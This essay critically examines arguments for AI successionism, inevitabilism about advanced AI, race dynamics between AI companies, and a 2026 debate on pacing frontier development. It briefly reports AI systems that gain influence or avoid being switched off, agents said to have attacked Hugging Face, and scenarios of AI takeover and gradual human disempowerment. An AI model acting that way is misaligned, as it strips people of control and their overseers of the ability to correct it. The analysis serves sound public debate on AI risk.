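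These writers help to explain why people find the idea attractive, and some supporters confirm their account. A contributor to Singularity Weblog's *What Is the Singularity?* complains that the concept does not yet provide a "positive and transcendental value" and wants to supply one. But the comparison with religious apocalypse fits other versions of the idea badly. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes no promise of eternal life, and Vinge thought that the singularity might lead to human extinction. Religious apocalypses also involve disasters, but the faithful are usually saved.

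A claim can resemble a religious belief and still be true. The physicist Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the big bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of divine creation. Later evidence supported the big bang. Yudkowsky made the general point in a 2007 essay on "reversed stupidity", arguing that a flying-saucer cult's belief in aliens is not evidence that aliens do not exist.

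The comparison does justify some suspicion of the forecasters. When people want a claim to be true, the number who believe it is weaker evidence for it. Critics have suspected that forecasters predict advanced AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 and found no such pattern in past predictions. They did find that more than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing.

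Kurzweil replies that he was not looking for a substitute for religion. He says he began to study trends in technology because he wanted to know when his inventions would be ready for the market. That is a good answer to questions about his data on computing, but he has also encouraged the comparison with religion. Fisher and Severini recount that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

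Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 can at least be checked on a known date. Some religious predictions could be checked in the same way. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he did not appear, some of them decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. A forecast of a singularity would be equally hard to refute if its supporters redefined the word whenever a date passed.

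## Whether evolution gives a reason to welcome machine successors

Even if evolution does lead to minds greater than ours, people could still ask whether to welcome those minds as their replacements. Some influential people in technology do. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as the physicist Max Tegmark recalls in a passage that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats. The general argument runs:

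1. Evolution tends towards greater intelligence.
2. Machines will be the next bearers of intelligence and will surpass humans.
3. Humans should therefore accept their replacement by machines, or help to bring it about.

The argument goes from premises about what happens to a conclusion about what people should do, so it needs a claim about value to connect them. One candidate is that people should help evolution go where it tends to go, which would make evolution relevant but is hard to believe. It is easier to believe that more intelligence makes the world better, whoever has it. But evolution would then be irrelevant, because people would have a reason to build greater minds even if evolution tended towards less intelligence.

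### Children, designs and the will of the universe

Moravec expected the machines he called "mind children" to work for people at first and then seek their own fortunes, while humans, like aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as less alarmed than many people because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". His hope depends on the machines continuing what people care about. A parent can want that without any theory of evolution. But parents do not usually love their children for being more powerful than they are, and would not accept being pushed out of the house by them.

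Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. This argument, even if it is correct, does not show that people should welcome succession.

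Sutton welcomes machine successors partly because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building a mind would be a great success. He also takes "the point of view of the universe" and sees four great stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways. Machines could go on to design other machines.

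Today's AI does not fit this description well. Developers train a network on data and then struggle to explain how it works, which is closer to breeding than to designing a bridge. If design does replace replication, new minds will no longer come from the process that produced humans, so the past direction of that process would be a poor guide to what they will be like.

Sutton's *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concludes that people should embrace it. Inevitability alone doesn't support that conclusion, since everyone's death is inevitable and nobody has to embrace it or bring it forward. In the interview, Sutton was more careful, saying that whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them feels to him like a choice. If so, the four stages don't settle which to choose. Patel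 replied that kinship wouldn't settle it either, because people would worry about handing power to their own descendants if those descendants were going to be Nazis.

The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement wants to speed up technological progress and bases its case on physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. In his view, life does this well and intelligent life does it better, so the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations. The movement aims to follow this "will of the universe" and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

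The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in 2025, according to a *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He looks in particular for consciousness and an ability to keep evolving and producing new kinds of experience. These conditions make his position much easier to defend than e/acc's, because they allow him to reject a successor that wins the competition but has no inner life. They also mean that he cannot decide which successors to welcome on evolutionary grounds alone.

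### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Facts can still matter in ethics if he is right. If a river is about to flood and people ought to avoid drowning, they ought to leave. But the claim that people ought to avoid drowning doesn't follow from facts about the river, so the argument has to include it separately.

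A defender of succession could add the missing claim that people ought to help evolution along. The argument would then be valid, but the claim has absurd consequences. Bacteria tend to evolve resistance to antibiotics, and the claim implies that doctors should help this happen, though they are right to try to prevent it. One reader replied to Beff Jezos with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

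The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave the classic version of this objection in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture at Oxford in 1893. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution might explain both kinds of feeling, but it gives no reason to prefer either. Huxley concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the struggle for existence, which he called the "cosmic process". He compared society to a garden, which survives only while a gardener keeps out the plants that would take over.

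Critics answered that the gardener is also a product of nature, and Huxley conceded that, strictly speaking, ethical life is part of evolution. But if everything people do is part of evolution, then refusing to build a successor is as much a part of it as building one, so the principle of going along with evolution gives no reason to choose either.

Fifty years later his grandson, the biologist Julian Huxley, used the same lecture series to argue that evolution does show people a direction worth following. He later popularised the word "transhumanism". He still centred his view on people because he thought further progress depended on them.

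The e/acc argument has a further problem, because the physics is weaker than the movement needs. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the supposed principle, that thermodynamics favours ever more complex and intelligent life, as the core of the movement. One of the results behind it compares a process with its exact reversal:

probability of the process / probability of its reversal = e^S

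Here S is the entropy that the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This explains why a dropped glass shatters and the pieces never jump back together, but it does not mean that a glass on a table is more likely to fall than to stay put. Comparing two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each of them, so no general law favours the one that uses the most energy.

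Even a law that perfectly predicted the course of evolution would not show that the outcome is good. For example, the fact that a forest fire produces entropy much faster than a living forest does is not a reason to start a fire.

Beff Jezos also predicts that people will come to see attachment to the human form as they now see the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. This compares a value with a factual belief. Astronomers disproved the belief, but a person can want humanity to survive without believing anything false about its location or importance. He adds that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared their descendants. That may be true, but it does not follow that those species had a duty to make way for us.

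### What selection rewards

Evolution appeals to people partly because "fittest" sounds like "best". T. H. Huxley also warned against confusing the two, noting that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Beff Jezos confuses them when he cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when individuals differ more in fitness. In the theorem, "fitness" means success at reproducing, so a computer virus that copied itself onto every machine on Earth would be extremely fit.

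Beff Jezos addresses the possibility that machines might spread without being conscious. He thinks such "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones, because intelligence becomes conscious beyond a certain scale. If he is right, competition would at least produce successors with experiences of their own, but he gives no evidence for this. Consciousness may well have helped animals, but that does not mean every efficient machine will need it, just as aircraft do not need the feathers that help birds.

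In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander treats the risk that machine successors would lack consciousness as unresolved. Consciousness may come with any advanced information processing, or only a small subset of useful minds may have it. Bostrom once described a world full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them as "a Disneyland without children". Alexander has similar worries about art and curiosity. A machine with almost any goal would study physics, because physics helps it build things, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and intense selection for some other goal could remove it.

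Merging with machines, as Kurzweil hopes to do, might avoid this by keeping something human in the successor. Alexander doubts that it would last. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Then the programs became so good that the human added nothing. If the same happened elsewhere, competition would favor merged beings that dropped their human part. But chess has a single measure of success, and merged beings could survive if they valued their human part enough to accept the disadvantage of keeping it.

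### The charge of eugenic ancestry

Gebru and Torres argue in a 2024 paper that the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, has its moral roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices survive in this group, that its systems harm marginalised people, and that its language of "benefiting humanity" helps it avoid accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of why companies spend so much on AGI.

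Julian Huxley, who was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, is the clearest link between eugenics and transhumanism. Torres (2025) also compares the aims of the two movements in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Eugenicists favoured certain groups within the human species, whereas the investor Peter Thiel wants technology to turn humans into very different, immortal beings.

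James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing transhumanism, replied to earlier versions of the charge in 2023. They compared the acronym to a conspiracy theory because it groups movements that disagree with one another as if they were a single plan, and they pointed to transhumanism's roots in the Enlightenment. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books on related themes, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) rightly objects to a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism, since wanting people to live longer and think better is very different from wanting them gone.

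An idea's descent from eugenics, like its resemblance to a religion, cannot show that it is false or wrong. Similar reasoning is a stronger objection. Eugenicists ranked people by traits such as intelligence, treated those ranked higher as more valuable, and let the state decide who should reproduce. As a result, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people. People who argue that humans should give way because machines are cleverer use the same kind of ranking, and they also repeat the coercion unless others are free to refuse. The objection does not apply to people who want to enhance only themselves, since they neither rank nor coerce others.

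Torres (2026) thinks in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the difference between machines and enhanced humans matters less than it seems. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines but want to become "posthuman" themselves. Torres argues that ordinary humans would die out then too, because they would be useless to the posthumans and use up resources. The fear is reasonable given how humans have treated other species, but it assumes that posthumans would keep people only if they were useful. People already protect many animals that are of no use to them.

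### An argument that needs no evolution

The case for successors is stronger without evolution:

1. Machines could have lives as good as human lives, or much better, or achieve things that humans never could.
2. Such lives and achievements have value whatever the beings are made of.
3. A future that contains them could therefore be better than a future without them.

This argument doesn't depend on what came before humans, so it would work just as well for a machine that appeared by accident. It also gives a better meaning to "the point of view of the universe", the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's phrase for the idea that one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of another. A conscious machine's welfare would count under that idea, but so would the welfare of everyone now alive.

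To apply the argument to a particular machine, defenders of the argument would have to show that the machine is conscious, and its own descriptions of its feelings, however fluent, would not be enough. They would also have to show that its life goes well for it, since a conscious machine might suffer. Alexander would also want a society of distinct individuals, and doubts whether many copies of one model would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Defenders who appeal to a machine's achievements have a different burden. A proof produced by an unconscious machine may be valuable to people who understand it, but if no people are left, it is much less clear that the proof is valuable to anyone.

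Suppose a machine passed these tests. The title of *Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, gives the British cosmologist's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But consciousness gives a being a claim to decent treatment, not to someone else's place. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that some might be more like citizens. Accepting them as citizens would not require existing citizens to leave.

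The arrival of machines could justify our removal only if they mattered much more than people do. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, notes that most philosophers put humans at the top of the moral scale and asks whether anything could stand higher. If greater intelligence were enough for higher standing, a brilliant person would count for more than an average one, which few people accept. A defender could answer that the gap between machines and people would be more like the one between a human and a dog. Even a gap that large would not show that the higher being may kill the lower one to make room.

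A defender might appeal instead to the total amount of welfare. If only the total counts, ten billion slightly happier machines would justify replacing eight billion people. The same reasoning would justify replacing those people with ten billion slightly happier humans, which hardly anyone would accept. Living people have rights, plans and attachments that a larger total does not cancel, whereas if nobody creates the machines, no machine loses anything. Some philosophers think that failing to create happy beings makes the world worse, but few of them would let that override the rights of people already here.

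Alexander illustrates the point with an alien fleet that plans to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own, but he thinks people would still be right to fight them. He would be most willing to accept a successor that did not replace people by force. Sutton also says change should be voluntary. If everyone freely chose to have no children and lived out a full life, machines could succeed humanity without killing anyone. But billions of people would have to agree, and Kulveit points out that most people want their own children to inherit the future. He adds that current humans have no right to decide this for everyone who might come after them.

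Some people propose handing decisions to AI without replacing humans. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity* that many people there see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea in late November 2026, though Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts that he meant it. Because people could live well under such an arrangement, its supporters need not claim that machines matter more than people, but they do need evidence that the machines would decide well and a reason to think people would not mind losing control over their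 own future.

The possible size of a machine future is also a reason to wait. Suppose that successors could flourish for a billion years. A delay of 100 years would use up one ten-millionth of that time. If a century of research reduced the chance of handing the world to unconscious machines by one percentage point, the gain would be 100,000 times as large as the loss. Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003 about reducing the risk of extinction.

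Waiting to build a successor is harder to justify if humanity might die out first. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved, but suggest planning a successor that could carry on that value if something like an incurable virus threatened to kill everyone. Such a successor would not displace people who could otherwise have survived. The case for a successor is much weaker if AI itself is the threat, because a machine that wiped out humanity while pursuing a badly specified goal would be unlikely to preserve what people valued.

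## Whether the outcome is inevitable

The case for waiting assumes that people are able to wait. Inevitabilists deny this, usually for one or more of four reasons:

1. Inventions do not depend on their inventors, because somebody else would soon have made them.
2. Technology develops by its own logic, so people end up adopting whatever works best.
3. Companies and countries in a race cannot afford to hold back.
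4. Competition favours organisations that replace people with machines, even if hardly anyone wants this.

They also disagree about what is inevitable. Some mean that somebody will build superhuman AI, others that machines will do nearly all the work, and others that people will lose control of the future. An argument that somebody will build superhuman AI may show nothing about who will control it.

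### Inventions that would have come anyway

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has published one of the boldest recent statements of inevitabilism. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. They say any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

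People who think the outcome is inevitable mainly cite the fact that inventors often make the same thing independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Kevin Kelly makes a similar argument in *What Technology Wants*, citing a list of 23 people who made incandescent lamps before Edison. But he concludes only that the general kind of invention is inevitable, not its particular form.

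Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal achieves little, but weak evidence about what a rule binding everyone would achieve. Suppose 30 teams are trying to invent something, each with an independent 10% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If one team gives up, the chance is still 95%, but if a treaty lowers every team's chance to 1%, it falls to 26%.

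The examples also leave out inventions that nobody made, which historians cannot list. Inventors who succeed at the same time often have the same customers in mind. Hall and Héroult both knew that aluminium was expensive and that new generators had made electricity much cheaper.

Barnett and colleagues use the telescope to show that inventions have to come in a certain order, because nobody could build one before people knew how to grind lenses. Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by the 1280s, but the first known patent application for a telescope dates from 1608, and a second inventor applied within weeks. The telescope was therefore a simultaneous invention, but one that came after a delay of three centuries. A determinist can reply that the earlier lenses were not good enough. That may be true, but anyone can explain a delay afterwards by adding a missing requirement, so determinism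 predicts less than it seems to.

The similarities between isolated civilisations have limits too. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids and tax officials. However, the peoples of ancient Mexico knew about the wheel and put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as archaeologists know, never on carts. Carts were not useful to them because, unlike the Spanish, they had no large animals to pull them.

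### Whether the most efficient method always wins

Technological determinism is the theory that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a classic version in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any method people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in a factory, an army or a school. Once people can measure which method works best, he argued, they no longer really choose, because anyone who refuses it loses to those who accept it. Each technique also creates problems that call for further techniques, as cars led to traffic lights and parking meters, so the system grows without anyone directing it.

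Ellul denied being a fatalist. In a foreword to the American edition, he explained that he was describing what would happen if people did nothing about it.

A modest determinism is hard to reject. In *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger keller points out that rice needs irrigation, which somebody has to pay for and control, so a society that grows rice will probably be organised differently from one that doesn't. But keller, who is more of a determinist than most people, still criticises Mechanize's essay for offering almost no argument that an automated world would be good.

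Social constructionists, who study how people's aims and conflicts shape technology, object that "efficient" has no meaning until somebody decides what a machine is for. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this case in 1984 with the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while many women and older people considered it unsafe, so the groups had different ideas of what a better bicycle would be. The historian David Noble found a similar choice in the automation of machine tools after the Second World War. In one system, a machinist made a part once while the machine recorded the movements. In the other, engineers wrote the instructions in an office. Noble argued that managers preferred the second system because it gave them more control over the workers.

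These histories show that people's aims influence which designs succeed, but they do not show that any design could have succeeded. Programmed tools could cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could make by hand. The low "safety bicycle" eventually replaced the high-wheeler nearly everywhere, as a determinist would expect.

Schneider's *Shells and peripherals* quotes the historian Leo Marx, who objected to treating technology as an agent: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also defends human agency. His 2023 essay *There Is No A.I.* argues that people should think of AI as a tool, and of a language model as a new form of collaboration among everyone whose writing went into it. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he warned that people can make a machine seem intelligent by lowering their own standards. He also described how early design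 choices become hard to reverse. MIDI, a 1980s standard for connecting synthesisers, represents music as keys going down and up, and musicians still work within its limits.

Lanier is right that people write the programs, supply the data and pay for the computers, but a group can produce a result that none of its members chose. Every driver in a traffic jam decided to drive, and none wanted the jam. The strongest argument for inevitability is that people's separate choices about technology will add up in the same way, which doesn't require technology to have a will of its own.

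### The race as a game

Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. He also thought competition would favour dangerous, unrestricted machines over ones with built-in safety rules, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable.

Whether he is right depends on how much competitors gain by racing. Suppose two companies each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives one company's payoff for each combination, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

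| Company's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone wins a prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If a company gets 4 by racing alone, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this problem, the prisoner's dilemma, to the leading AI companies.

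Now suppose that a company racing alone might lose control of what it builds, and that this danger cuts the payoff from 4 to 2. The best choice then depends on the probability, p, that the rival will restrain:

- Restraint pays 3p on average.
- Racing pays 2p + (1 − p), which equals 1 + p.

Restraint is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above one half. With the same technology and interests, two companies will hold back if they trust each other and race if they don't.

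More competitors make trust harder. If a company has five rivals, and one racer is enough to spoil the benefits of restraint, each rival has to be about 87% likely to restrain for there to be an even chance that all five do (0.87^5 is about one half). A single company that sees no danger can also start a race. It still values racing alone at 4, so it will race, and a cautious rival that knows this will get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The cautious rival should hold back only if a second racer would make disaster so much more likely that mutual racing was worth less than 0.

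Governments can change these payoffs. Even if racing alone has a payoff of 4, a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes restraint the better choice in every case. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to be more than 2.

Companies that compete repeatedly can also punish each other. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A company that races first gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so holding back is at least as good if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. An intelligence explosion would undermine this arrangement, because a company that expected to win outright would not worry about later rounds.

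The race argument therefore holds only for some payoffs. The payoffs depend on how dangerous people think the technology is, what the law punishes and how well competitors can observe one another, but Vinge treats them as fixed.

### When people have held back

Barnett and colleagues think people can give up a technology only if they have a good substitute. Countries can do without nuclear power, for example, because they can burn coal and gas. When a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they expect that every attempt to prevent it will fail. Their examples include Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded, and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

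Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have done it. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed. This is a fair reply, and it means that cloning is weak evidence about technologies that bring quick advantages. Individual scientists may also ignore a widely shared norm. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

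Biological weapons are a harder case for both sides. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 convention banned such weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous programme. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. As Vinge would have predicted, one country's restraint did not stop another. Yet the United States did not restart its own programme, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones, so falling behind put it at little disadvantage.

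Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test, since nothing else can do what they do. Many countries wanted them, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspections, treaties and the protection of powerful allies persuaded many countries not to build a bomb, though they could have. The weapons still exist, so countries have succeeded in limiting the technology but have not given it up.

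The closest precedent for slowing AI comes from biology. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in 1975 they met in Asilomar, California, and agreed on precautions for resuming the work. The pause lasted months, involved a small, publicly funded community, and threatened no company's revenue.

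AI is harder to hold back than cloning or germ warfare because each improvement can earn money almost immediately. But its most advanced forms are easier to monitor than a germ laboratory, since they require huge data centres and chips that very few factories can make.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. This concession is significant because delays can be long. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire did not begin printing books in Arabic script until the 1720s, well over two centuries after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about whether bans or weak demand caused the delay. If AI safety depends on researchers learning to control AI before it becomes too powerful, even a delay of a few years could change the outcome.

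### Selection without a decision

People might lose control of the future even if no company or country raced to build AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. Businesses that leave more decisions to AI will tend to outcompete those that do not, and the systems that spread may be the ones best at gaining influence or avoiding being switched off.

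*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose influence over society without any hostile machine. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, those institutions have less reason to serve people. The changes may also reinforce one another, for example if companies run by AI use their wealth to obtain laws that favor them.

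Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose that businesses run by AI start with 1% of an economy and grow 10% a year, while all others grow 5%. They would need about 99 years to reach half of the economy. If they grew 30% a year, they would need about 22. A tax or rule that removed their advantage would stop the shift.

Oil-producing countries provide a rough historical test. A government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers, and many such governments are undemocratic. Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. The pressure Kulveit and his co-authors describe may be real, but Norway suggests that institutions can resist it if people build them early enough. The comparison is imperfect because an oil state still needs people to run it. Both papers propose countermeasures, so neither treats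 the loss of human control as certain.

### How belief in inevitability feeds the race

Fisher and Severini call writers who are certain that AI will transform society the "strong" camp, and those who think it likely the "weak" camp. Both camps have to show three things: that machines can be intelligent and people could recognise it, that the long-term pattern of history will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The strong camp has to be certain of all three. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and treated them as independent, should be only about 73% sure that all three are true.

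The cautious forecasts may be influenced more by the confident ones than they appear. Fisher and Severini point out that Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, many of whom had probably absorbed those same arguments. In a more recent survey, only 31% of those invited replied. Fisher and Severini also criticise Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who avoids claiming that the universe has a purpose but treats technology as having its own fate.

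Their most important point is that believing an outcome is inevitable can help make it happen. If enough powerful competitors believe that artificial general intelligence is coming whatever they do, each will try to build it first. In the race game, whether belief has this effect depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is only 2, a company that believes its rivals will never hold back sets p close to zero and races, which gives its rivals good reason to do the same. If the payoff is 4, belief makes no difference, because companies race even when they trust each other.

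Belief in inevitability also has commercial uses. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* observes that venture capitalists want to hear deterministic claims in sales pitches, and that critics of technology often make such claims too. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". This is consistent with their theory, in which people can choose the timing, but it also means that they benefit if readers believe them.

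Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, replies that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Humanity is not very coordinated now, he admits, but a more deliberate civilisation could choose its path through the possible technologies. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, makes a more practical reply in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. He wants people to build powerful AI that keeps humans in charge, and compares the task to developing renewable energy. Subsidies helped make solar panels cheap sooner than the market alone would have. But solar power succeeded by becoming cheaper than its rivals, and AI that keeps people involved might remain more expensive than AI that replaces them.

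### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The statement described the race much as Vinge had, with each company and country under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. But the signatories concluded that people lacked the tools to slow down together, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

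Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust rules, which stop competitors from colluding, might prevent AI companies from agreeing to a pause. Lawmakers responsible for state AI safety laws nevertheless urged the companies in September to agree on and adopt a framework for pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that a more capable group of agents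 with similar faults might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

In November he proposed principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
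- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next.
- Further rules would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He rejects the view that the outcome is inevitable, but he accepts part of the race argument. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His plan combines restraint at home with controls on chip exports to China. If the controls worked, they would slow China down and make restraint less of a disadvantage, but they could also make China less willing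 to cooperate if it saw them as an attempt to win the race.

The waiting period directly slows the self-improvement loop. In the growth models, a fixed minimum time between generations rules out a literal singularity, although growth can still be very fast. Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving its successors, which makes the cycle about 11% longer if a generation takes four months. Amodei suggests legislating a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would make the cycle about 50 to 75% longer.

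OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

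The proposal does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the race game, these omissions leave both the chance of being caught and the penalty at zero. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the OpenAI article, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh on a first proposal, but until somebody fills the gaps, a company would have no more reason to hold back than before.

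Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen had similarly accused some chief executives of wanting a government-protected cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

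The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than small ones, and a slower race may suit whoever is leading. But a rule is not bad just because a company stands to gain from it. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would mainly burden the leaders, whereas a costly licence for every developer would protect them. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because the "defection of one company" could put the public at risk.

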